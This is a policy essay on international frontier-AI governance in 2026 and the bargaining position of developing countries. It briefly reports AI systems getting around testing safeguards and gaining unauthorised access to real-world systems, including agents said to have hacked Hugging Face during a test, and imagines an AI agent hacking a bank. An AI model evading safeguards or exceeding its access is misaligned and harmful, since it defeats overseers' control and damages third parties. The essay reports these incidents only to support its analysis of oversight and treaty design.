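Under the ozone and nuclear treaties, developing countries gave something up in return for help. Rules on frontier AI risks would mostly restrain companies in the United States and China, so most developing countries could support them without giving up much. Yet the usual account of AI diplomacy is that rich states want safety rules and poor states want access.

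Governments' actions in 2026 only partly fit that account. The United States rejected international rules, while Kenya and South Africa asked for mandatory testing of frontier models. But most developing countries signed neither of the autumn's two main appeals on frontier AI.

### The United States and China

The US government used to be more willing to discuss severe risks with other states. In May 2024 it joined 26 other countries and the European Union in a ministerial statement at the Seoul summit. They agreed that AI could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, according to the British government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Ten members of the Group of 77, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed the non-binding statement.

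President Trump's administration, by contrast, opposes global governance of AI. His delegate dismissed the idea in New Delhi, and seven months later, at the UN in September 2026, Trump himself rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. In June, the US-led Pax Silica alliance won 35 countries' support for a joint statement on AI's opportunities. US officials presented AI as a driver of growth rather than a technology to constrain, according to IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026).

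Some American politicians want controls on AI at home. In July, lawmakers proposed letting the US government order the rapid shutdown of AI tools that may threaten the public, according to Nationnews' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). But even if Congress passed strict rules for American companies, the United States could refuse to let an international body enforce them.

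China has been more supportive of oversight in principle. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, its vice minister of technology, Wu Zhaohui, said AI should always remain under human control and that people should be able to review, monitor and trace it, Courthouse News reported. He also said that every country has a right to use AI, regardless of size or strength. Chinese officials have called for both safety and access ever since, most recently in WAICO's founding agreement. But this position does not commit China to letting outsiders test Chinese models.

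Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese government said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

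China's wording is almost the same as Wu's three years earlier, so it is probably not a concession. Trump's remark, made two months after his UN speech, is more of a change. It is still far from support for a treaty, because he could agree on guardrails with Xi alone. Developing countries would benefit if such a deal made frontier models safer, but they would have no part in writing it.

### The Norwegian and Finnish call

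Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September, the day before the General Assembly's annual debate opened. The signatories warned that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. According to Aguirre, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a test that OpenAI ran that summer.

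The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
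- UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing but did not promise to pass laws requiring it. They asked UN members only to "explore" a new institution, and they proposed no treaty or limit on model capabilities. Aguirre welcomed the week's appeals but wanted every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm, halt the most dangerous capabilities, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market.

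The leaders also said that governments should strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. Poorer countries could cite this statement and the request about trusted evaluation when asking for help with testing, though neither mentions money or compute.

Reports of the number of signatories differ because some people counted leaders and others counted countries. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) reported 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission. By 20 November there were 32 states and the Commission, according to UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, quoted by Global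 Issues. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) noted that the United States and China were absent in September.

Five of the original 20 countries belong to the Group of 77: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. India and Brazil did not sign at the launch. Gill gave a total but did not name the twelve states that joined later, so either country could be among them.

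Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, which was also among the first 20, have signed China's WAICO agreement too. These governments evidently see no conflict between joining a Chinese organisation to gain access and backing a European appeal for testing.

### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call on 9 November. It is separate from the statement that the United States refused to sign at the 2025 Paris summit. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

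The Paris Call began with six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. By 20 November, Gill counted 17 states and ten AI developers. Three days later, Macron cited 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, allAfrica reported. The 18 leaders may represent fewer than 18 countries if any country had two signatories, as Finland did in September.

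Gill and Macron did not name the newer signatories, so their totals do not show whether India, Brazil, Kenya or South Africa had joined. No developing country was prominent at the launch.

Some of the companies that would have to do the testing have signed the Paris Call, which gives it an advantage over the Norwegian and Finnish appeal. But they promised outside tests only "where appropriate", and the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. Macron argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles before they can sell in a market. If governments wrote that condition into law, a developer that refused would lose customers. The European Union could probably make such a threat work, but a small country acting alone might lose access to the model.

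### Which developing countries have signed

The table compares the September call with two earlier non-binding texts on severe risks from frontier AI.

| State | Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Norwegian and Finnish call, at launch in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brazil | Yes | No | No |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Africa | No | No | Yes |
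| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | No |

Kenya is the only one of the seven that signed all three. India and Nigeria acknowledged severe risks in 2023 and 2024, so their absence in September does not mean they deny the danger. The 2026 appeal also went further than the Seoul statement, because its signatories proposed an international institution with a role in verification. India might well object to such an institution, because Jaishankar has defended each nation's right to shape its own AI.

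Developing countries have shown only limited support for rules on frontier AI. Three of the five Group of 77 members that signed at the launch are wealthy, and none is among the least developed countries. In its July statement, the Group of 77 backed safe AI but did not propose rules for frontier models.

Rich countries are divided too. Germany, Canada and Australia signed at the launch, but Britain and Japan did not. Jahangir and Hendrix reported that Japan's prime minister highlighted existing voluntary principles in her UN speech.

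### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN tried to bring the two agendas together at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Xinhua reported in Chinese that more than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part. Global Issues reported beforehand that ministers from Norway and Finland would attend, that the United States would send a senior diplomat, and that the organisers expected Chinese experts. The summit's agenda left out military AI and included a roundtable on access, inclusion and linguistic diversity.

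The summit's main text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Bletchley declaration had already welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity, but the Bridgetown text asked for investment.

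Participants also called for stronger institutions to handle AI risks, particularly in the Global South. They proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips. These pools would have a safety use as well as an economic one, because a government cannot test an open model on its own data and in its own languages without machines to run it on.

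Prime Minister Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. She probably meant the call by Norway and Finland. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded that call.

The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome, so governments did not have to argue over each sentence or vote on it. The Call to Action is good evidence of what the hosts wanted, but weaker evidence of what other developing countries would accept in a treaty.

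Mottley argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI cannot protect its people. In a public conversation with Guterres, she agreed that a frontier AI developer should have to compensate a Barbadian bank hacked by one of its agents, allAfrica reported. She also said that her government should have a "kill switch" for the developer's models in an emergency, and that this had to be a condition of sale.

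A condition of sale could work for a model that a ministry rents over the internet. The contract might require the company to suspend the ministry's accounts within an hour of an order. A downloaded open model would be harder to stop, because the government would have to find and shut down every machine running it.

The hacked bank is an even harder case because the agent might belong to criminals who bought access in another country. Barbados could switch off every system it had purchased without affecting them. Only the developer could cut off their access, and Barbados has no contract with the developer that covers this. The American proposal for a shutdown power avoids this problem because the US government can give orders to companies on its territory. Barbados would need a treaty or the US government's cooperation to get the same result.

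The bank would face a similar obstacle in collecting compensation. If a court in Bridgetown ruled against a foreign AI company with no assets in Barbados, the bank would have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment. A treaty could require its parties to enforce such judgments.

Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, raised the same two agendas, saying that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but that its spread, especially in the Global South, needed to speed up. Microsoft sells AI services, so it stands to gain from that spread.

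### The Secretary-General's framework

At the summit, Guterres asked UN member states to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, which he wanted within a year. It would include shared safety measures; common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards; basic transparency requirements; and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Countries would also get support to implement it.

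Three days earlier, Gill had described the proposal more modestly, as a framework that countries could use to build their own AI safety infrastructure. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said. Guterres likewise said that no single approach would suit every country.

Such a framework could be useful without being binding. Suppose officials in Barbados found that a health chatbot gave dangerous advice in the local creole. If Barbados and Jamaica shared a test method and a format for incident reports, Jamaican officials could check their own version for the same fault within days. At present, each government would have to design its own test, and many have nobody to do it.

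National infrastructure would not be enough for the independent oversight that Guterres also wants. A ministry can test a model it buys, but to enter a laboratory in California or examine an unreleased system, it needs the developer's consent or an order from the developer's government. A voluntary framework could invite companies to consent, but those that most needed inspection might refuse.

Guterres went further at the Security Council the next day, calling for agreement on common baselines for frontier AI systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also said the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility. Developing countries have long used a similar principle in climate talks to argue that rich states should act first and pay more.

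At the first Global Dialogue in July, Guterres argued that AI would be safer wherever people used it if governments agreed on tests, risk measures and who is responsible for harm, in remarks the United Nations published. According to Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'*, he also told the meeting that any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust" and insisted on wider access to AI. In September he warned competitors against a "race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner, *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, 2026).

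But Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, eleven months before the deadline he set. Member states have not given anyone a mandate to write the framework, and his successor could drop it. If the work continues, the second Global Dialogue in May 2027 is an obvious place to discuss it.

### Why developing countries might want frontier rules

Frontier AI can harm countries that do not use it. Someone in one country can use a model built in another to attack a hospital or power grid in a third. Poorer countries have far fewer teams that can respond to such attacks, so the same one may do them more damage.

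Harm can also spread through shared suppliers. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor and chair of the Financial Stability Board, warned the G20 that AI was a new threat to an already shaky financial system. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026) write in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that many banks depend on the same few models and cloud providers, so the damage from one exploited weakness could spread rapidly. A central bank in a small economy has no authority over those providers. The Hugging Face incident raises a similar concern, because developers in many countries download open models from the platform.

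Rules on frontier AI could also save developing countries money. If an independent body tested each new model before release and published the results, dozens of ministries could use its findings and spend their own budgets on testing how well the models work in local languages. India and the United Arab Emirates, which want to build advanced models, have more mixed interests.

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, is among the clearest supporters of such rules from a developing country. She and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the work on safe and secure AI at the first Global Dialogue. They argue that developers should publish their safety protocols, report incidents, and release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. Costa Rica had joined the US-led Pax Silica alliance three months earlier, but Bogantes Zamora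 still advocates rules that Washington opposes.

Bogantes Zamora and Finlay also want a trust fund, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel, to pay for poorer countries to take part in the talks. They suggest that small groups of countries run joint regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of companies' products) and share the results. Both proposals would give developing countries practical experience of testing before they are asked to sign a treaty on it.

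### Why some distrust them

In September, Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", as Jahangir and Hendrix reported.

Whether slowing down favours the leading companies depends on how the rule is designed. If a treaty capped all models at today's highest level of capability, the leaders would have to stop and others could catch up. But if it let licensed developers go beyond the cap, and only companies that already had huge data centres and safety teams could get a licence, it would protect the leaders' advantage. India remembers the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent for this, because it permanently divides states into those with the bomb and those without.

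Restrictions on open models are a more immediate worry for countries that will never train a frontier system. A rule against publishing the weights of dangerous models could be sensible for safety, but it could also remove the cheapest way for a university in Dhaka or Accra to work with advanced AI. Testing could also become a barrier. The leaders who signed the September call wanted "qualified evaluators" to have access to models. If nearly all of those evaluators were in a few rich countries, a developer in Nairobi might have to pay foreign experts and wait for their help. Funding testers in Africa, Asia and Latin America would reduce that problem.

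Many governments also doubt that anyone will consult them. Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. Mottley had told the General Assembly in September that AI needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". *Bastian* (2026), in the Nassau newspaper The Tribune, reports that the Bahamas' innovation minister, Sebastian Bastian, asked for small island states to be part of global AI initiatives from the outset and warned that access would mean little without the capacity to use the technology. Mottley and Bastian were asking for a place in the talks, which is compatible with strict rules.

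Nigeria's objection is more about priorities. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," Vice President Kashim Shettima told the General Assembly on behalf of President Bola Tinubu. Shettima acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war but stressed its uses in health care, education, farming and government. A government with that view might accept tests on foreign frontier models if they came with help to use AI at home. It would be less likely to put scarce diplomatic time into a treaty that dealt only with catastrophe.

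Argentina's president, Javier Milei, said in the same debate that control over innovation lets some people limit what everyone else can create, and he promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively. More aid would not satisfy him. Argentina belongs to the Group of 77, so his government could block a common position in favour of binding frontier rules.

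## What can developing countries offer or withhold?

Argentina's government could block a common position on frontier rules, but that would not make anyone supply chips. To get compute or money from the major AI states, developing countries would have to offer something those states want, or credibly threaten to withhold it. A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would hurt the countries making it more than its target.

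The table assesses seven assets they might use.

| Asset | Who controls it | Could developing countries withhold it together? | Could the major AI states replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and markets | Governments, through bans, taxes and purchasing | Partly, through common purchasing rules | Not India's numbers, though few users pay much |
| Engineers | The engineers and their employers | No | Partly |
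| Critical minerals | Mining states, but China for much of the refining | For a few minerals | Usually, over several years |
| Data-centre sites and electricity | Governments and power companies | Unlikely, because they compete for investment | Usually |
| Local data | Governments, companies and communities | Partly, for data not yet released | With difficulty in small languages |
| UN votes | Each government | Yes | No, but they can choose another forum |
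| Legitimacy | Each government | Yes | Partly, through smaller alliances |

### Users and markets

OpenAI's managing director for India said in November that India had more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, including the United States (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users*, 2026). The number had doubled since January. He gave no total, but OpenAI had reported more than 100 million in February (杨, *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场*, 2026). If January's figure was close to February's, India had roughly 200 million weekly users by November.

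Most of OpenAI's users in India probably pay little or nothing. OpenAI launched a plan there for under $5 a month in August 2025, then made it free for a year for Indians who signed up from that November. If one in twenty of 200 million users paid $5 a month, OpenAI would earn $600 million a year, while a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs tens of billions of dollars. India is worth more to OpenAI as a future market than for what its users pay now.

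India showed with TikTok that it can close its market to a foreign app, but banning ChatGPT would be more painful. *India is OpenAI's biggest student market globally* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that India has more student users than any other country and that OpenAI is providing more than 100,000 licences to Indian institutions. The government would be taking a study tool away from millions of voters to put pressure on one company.

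Purchasing rules would cost less. Several countries could agree that their ministries will buy AI only from companies that promise to give notice before a shutdown. India would supply most of the buying power, but it could also demand the same terms for itself alone.

### Engineers

Indian engineers are important to American AI companies, but India's government cannot easily withhold them. People move for better pay and laboratories, and a ban on emigration would be harsh and unpopular. Working for an American company can also expose them to American policy. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, the order covered the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

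Employers in India have more influence here than the government does. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), a large Indian outsourcing company, will give Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 of its staff in 56 countries and build products with it for banks, hospitals and public bodies. Anthropic needs companies like TCS to reach those clients. But TCS also wants the business and would be unlikely to give it up so that Malawi could get a share of a compute pool.

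### Minerals, sites and data

Developing countries mine much of the world's copper, nickel and cobalt. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which produces most of the world's cobalt, suspended exports in 2025 and then introduced quotas, and the price rose sharply. This shows that a single mining state can affect world prices. But most cobalt goes into batteries and metal alloys, so a cobalt embargo would hurt carmakers much more than AI developers.

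China dominates several minerals that matter more for electronics, including gallium and rare earths. In June 2026 it expanded the system for reporting violations of its export controls on strategic minerals, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control*. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes China's restrictions on exporting gallium extraction technology, which make it harder for other countries to develop their own supply. A mineral embargo would therefore leave out some of the most useful materials unless China joined, and including China would strengthen a major AI state. Two large lithium producers, Argentina and Chile, have already joined Pax Silica.

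Governments have more direct control over data-centre sites, because they grant land and permits and often run the power grid. OpenAI has agreed with a TCS subsidiary to start with 100 megawatts of capacity in India, which could grow to one gigawatt. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts including cooling, the first stage could power 50,000 to 67,000 chips, more than India's public pool.

A government could refuse a data center, but the company would probably build in another country that wanted the investment. The government's bargaining position improves once the building is finished, because the company cannot move it. That position weakens again when the chips become outdated and the operator needs new ones from abroad.

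Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026) reports the Indian government's claim that the country generates nearly 20% of the world's data. That figure overstates India's leverage, because foreign companies run many of the services on which Indians create the data. The government has more control over public archives, health records and new recordings of smaller languages. *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) argues that language data is India's real advantage, since the country has 22 officially listed languages and hundreds more.

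A developer could pay speakers for new recordings, but doing this across hundreds of languages would be slow and expensive. India could not take back copies of a dataset after releasing it, so it would have to negotiate first, as African countries are trying to do with pathogen samples.

### Votes and legitimacy

The Group of 77 has enough votes to open UN treaty talks, and its members could refuse to support a text that the major AI states wrote. Each government can decide on its own not to sign, and loses little immediately by doing so.

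Wide membership would have practical value. If the United States and China agreed on limits by themselves, other states could reasonably call them a cartel protecting its lead. If 150 countries joined, a company trying to escape the limits would have fewer places to operate, and courts in more countries could enforce judgments against it.

China has worked hard for this kind of recognition, especially through WAICO, so it might make concessions to get it. The Trump administration would probably concede less, because it rejects global governance of AI and has its own alliance in Pax Silica.

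### The American order of June 2026

Despite these assets, developing countries depend on foreign chips, cloud services and models. On 12 June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it can use that dependence when it ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreigners from Americans, so it disabled both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

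The government was worried because researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could help find and possibly exploit software flaws, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic obeyed the order but replied that the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

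The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Fable 5 became widely available again, but Mythos 5 returned only for a group of US-based organisations that the government had approved, so foreign institutions still could not use the stronger model.

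Nothing suggests that the order was aimed at developing countries, and customers could use other models in the meantime. But a ministry that had built a service on Fable 5 would have lost it within hours, and a contract would not have helped, because Anthropic had to obey its own government. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

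In June, OpenAI agreed to give its new GPT-5.6 models first to customers that the US government had approved, and an executive order set up a voluntary framework for government checks on unreleased models. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October it was still unclear whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments, as Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. A developing country negotiating with an American company therefore could not know whether the company was free to promise it access to its models.

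These restrictions also give foreign customers some leverage. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) warned that American limits could shift foreign sales to Chinese rivals. Indian or Brazilian negotiators could use this argument in Washington, as long as Chinese models remain good and available.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Foreigners could still use Chinese AI through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But the controls would apply when a company deployed a model containing restricted technology abroad, for example in a foreign customer's data centre.

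The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. A university in Dhaka that has downloaded a Chinese model could keep using and adapting it. Access to new technology would be less secure, because new open-source exports of listed technology would need a licence, though the commerce ministry promised a simpler procedure for them.

China would ban some technology exports, including core technologies of large models trained on its most sensitive data and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). China can control models built from its data because their developers are on its territory, but India has no comparable power over a model that OpenAI trains in Texas.

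China at first seemed fairly permissive. A social media account affiliated with its state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading developers, had registered and obtained rights to release models openly and license them overseas (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). But AsiaOne noted that in July officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. In August, Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not decided how to balance openness with control.

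Chinese open models can therefore reduce developing countries' dependence on the United States. But these countries would still need chips, and the supply of new models could slow if China decided that openness no longer served its interests.

### How far India's public compute goes

India's national AI programme is a good test of self-reliance, because few developing countries could afford anything similar. Its five-year budget is about 104 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion), more than 40% of which goes to compute subsidies. Sahdev writes that Indian researchers and start-ups can rent chips from its shared pool for about 65 rupees (roughly 70 US cents) an hour.

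The chips come from foreign companies, including the American firms Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). In the first round of bidding, 69% of the chips were Nvidia H100s. India makes no equally good replacements.

India has not yet used much of this capacity either. By August the government had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). A pool of 38,000 chips could supply that in about ten days. This probably understates use, because the 20 Indian models the government also supports may have separate allocations, and companies may not have installed every chip. But a senior official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake" in India.

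The government responded by planning to let the companies that own the chips sell time on them to anyone in the world. In its next round, which covers 10,000 more chips, it will buy five years of use in advance to give the owners a secure income. India could offer some of the spare time to poorer countries. Using a thousand chips for a year would cost about 1 billion rupees, or roughly $11 million, at 115 rupees per chip per hour, the average winning price in the first three rounds. Commercial rates would be higher, and American export conditions might limit who could use the chips. Even so, this offer would give India something concrete to bring to treaty talks.

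Sahdev thinks the programme spends too much on chips, because compute gets cheaper even without subsidies while good language data stays scarce. He is probably right about prices, but the June order had nothing to do with price, and cheaper chips would not help a country that was denied permission to buy them. India's best protection is probably a combination of installed chips, downloaded open models and its own data. That would be enough for many public services but would not make India a rival to the leading American developers.

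### If there is no treaty

Each side's bargaining power depends on how well it would do if the talks failed.

| | Major AI states | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| What they would keep | Their chips, leading models and most foreign customers | Rented services, downloaded open models and freedom to write their own rules |
| What they would lose | Help in monitoring data centres and tracing attacks abroad, and wide acceptance of any limits they set | A legal claim to compute, money and training, protection against sudden cut-offs, and a say in frontier rules |
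| When they would notice | If dangerous systems spread beyond their control | As soon as they needed help or a supplier withdrew it |

Developing countries would lose more, and sooner, but their positions differ widely. India could negotiate with American companies by itself and fall back on its own pool, so it could risk rejecting a weak treaty. A small, poor country has no such alternative, and its absence would hardly affect the United States or China. The countries that most need a treaty therefore have the least leverage, so they would want India on their side.

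### A few developers or data centres anywhere

How much the major AI states need other countries depends on where the danger comes from. If only a handful of companies could build a dangerous model, and all of them were American or Chinese, the two governments could regulate their own companies and check each other's compliance. Other countries would benefit from such a deal, but their refusal to sign would not make it fail, so they could ask for little in return for signing.

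Suppose people could train or run dangerous systems in many ordinary data centres. Better methods could reduce the number of chips needed. If that number halved each year, a training run that needed 100,000 chips today would need 25,000 after two years, fewer than India has in its public pool. People could also remove the safeguards from an open model. Nobody can recall published weights, so governments would have to act at other points in the supply chain, as Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

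A treaty against that danger would need help from every country with many AI chips. Each would have to register large data centres, check who was renting them, and shut down unsafe work. A single country that refused could become a refuge. India plans to sell chip time worldwide, so a developer barred by other governments could rent chips in Mumbai unless the seller checked its customers. India's cooperation would therefore be worth paying for, much as it was when India stayed out of the ozone treaty.

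Even then, most of this leverage would belong to countries that have large data centres or could soon build them, such as India, Brazil, Malaysia and the Gulf states. The poorest countries would gain influence only if developers could realistically move there.

The United States could also try to avoid paying. It could refuse to export chips to uncooperative countries, or require sellers to track where their chips go. These measures would work better for new chips than for installed ones, and less well if China supplied replacements.

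India and other developing countries want data centres for economic reasons anyway, so they could say that they intend to build them and would accept outside inspections in exchange for compute. This would be a better bargain than threatening to shelter unsafe AI, and they would not need such a threat. It would also be reckless, since an accident or attack could hurt the host country too.

### Why separate deals weaken a common front

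Countries can get chips without a treaty. The Emirati company G42 is to build an eight-exaflop supercomputer in India under a deal formally agreed in May 2026, according to Joshi. Prokerala reported that India's 40 public supercomputers are rated at 0.068 exaflops combined. The true gap is probably smaller, because AI machines are usually rated on less precise calculations. Even so, India would have been foolish to reject the machine in the hope of a better offer from the UN.

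A country can benefit from a separate deal that hurts the rest of its group. Suppose ten countries together had a one-in-three chance of winning a treaty worth $100 million to each of them. Each could expect about $33 million on average. If a supplier offered three of them separate deals worth $50 million each, all three would do better by accepting. If the other seven could not win the treaty without them, they would get nothing, and the supplier would have spent $150 million to avoid the risk of a $1 billion bill. The supplier's advantage does not depend on these exact figures, because it only has to satisfy the few countries whose departure would break the group.

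The deals also give a country something to lose. A government with a half-finished data centre would hesitate to support a treaty clause that angered the state licensing its chips, and its objection could keep the clause out of a Group of 77 text.

The United States now promotes such arrangements through its American AI Exports Program, which offers other countries complete packages of American AI technology. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that a country's ability to build critical digital infrastructure may come to depend on White House approval. A Chinese university is not a neutral source on American policy, but the June order makes the concern reasonable. Chinese packages could create the same problem if the October controls became strict.

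Developing countries could limit the damage without giving up their deals. They could agree on a few minimum terms, such as notice before a cut-off, and insist on them in every contract. Publishing the contracts would let each government see whether the others had kept to the agreement. A supplier could still offer better prices to the first country that dropped the terms, and a government facing an election might well accept.

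## Can one treaty contain both access rights and frontier-risk rules?

Minimum terms, such as notice before access is cut off, would be harder to break in a treaty. But the governments that would have to promise them want other things from a treaty. The major powers are beginning to agree about AI's most catastrophic risks, while India and many other developing countries are concerned first with who can use frontier models and on what conditions, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from a security-policy centre in Geneva. A single text could serve both groups, and parts of it would be easy to write. Most of the difficulty would come from open models, technology transfer, the location of chips, and inspections.

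### Testing, incident reports and emergencies

Local testing is the easiest subject for a treaty to cover under both access rights and frontier-risk rules. People in Nairobi who test a health chatbot in Swahili could also check whether a frontier model that refuses to help with a cyberattack in English still refuses in Swahili. The developer and any government worried about such an attack would want to know the result. Funding these testers would therefore build Kenya's capacity while also serving as a safety measure for the United States.

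*Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (Bello, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, would require researchers at a proposed international AI facility to build the capacity to evaluate models before they get access to its compute and models. This order makes sense if donors pay for the evaluators, but otherwise the countries with the fewest engineers will wait longest for compute.

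Incident sharing also helps both sides. A treaty could require each party to name an office that reports serious incidents in a common format within, say, 72 hours. Rivals already share some warnings of this kind. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that the United States gives satellite-tracking data to other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in space. AI reports are more sensitive, because describing how somebody got past a model's safeguards also shows others how to do it. Every party could therefore get a short warning immediately and the technical details after the developer had fixed the fault.

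Emergency help would matter most to small states. A ransomware attack in 2022 hit more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies and cost the country about 2.4% of its annual GDP, according to *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025). A treaty could oblige states with large cybersecurity teams to send help, and developers to answer emergency calls at any hour. Sharing defensive AI tools would be harder, because a model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can also find them for an attacker. The US government restricted two Anthropic models in June over this concern. Donors might prefer to send a team that uses the model without leaving it behind.

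War gives poorer countries another reason to want their own computing power. According to *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper from the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (Stauffacher, 2026), attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 caused outages that spread to banks, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict. Computing power spread across several regions would be safer for civilians but harder to monitor.

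### Open models

Many governments have to choose between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). A ban on publishing weights would remove the second option. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) recommended that India include a commitment to open-weight models and responsible licensing in the New Delhi summit's declaration.

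Frontier-risk rules conflict with access rights because nobody can withdraw a model's weights after publication. A treaty could let developers publish any model below an agreed danger level. A more capable model would first have to pass independent tests, and until then its developer could offer it only as an online service. Most ministries would lose little at first, since services such as tax helplines don't need the most capable models. But if the danger level stayed fixed while ordinary models improved, the restriction would cover a growing number of useful models.

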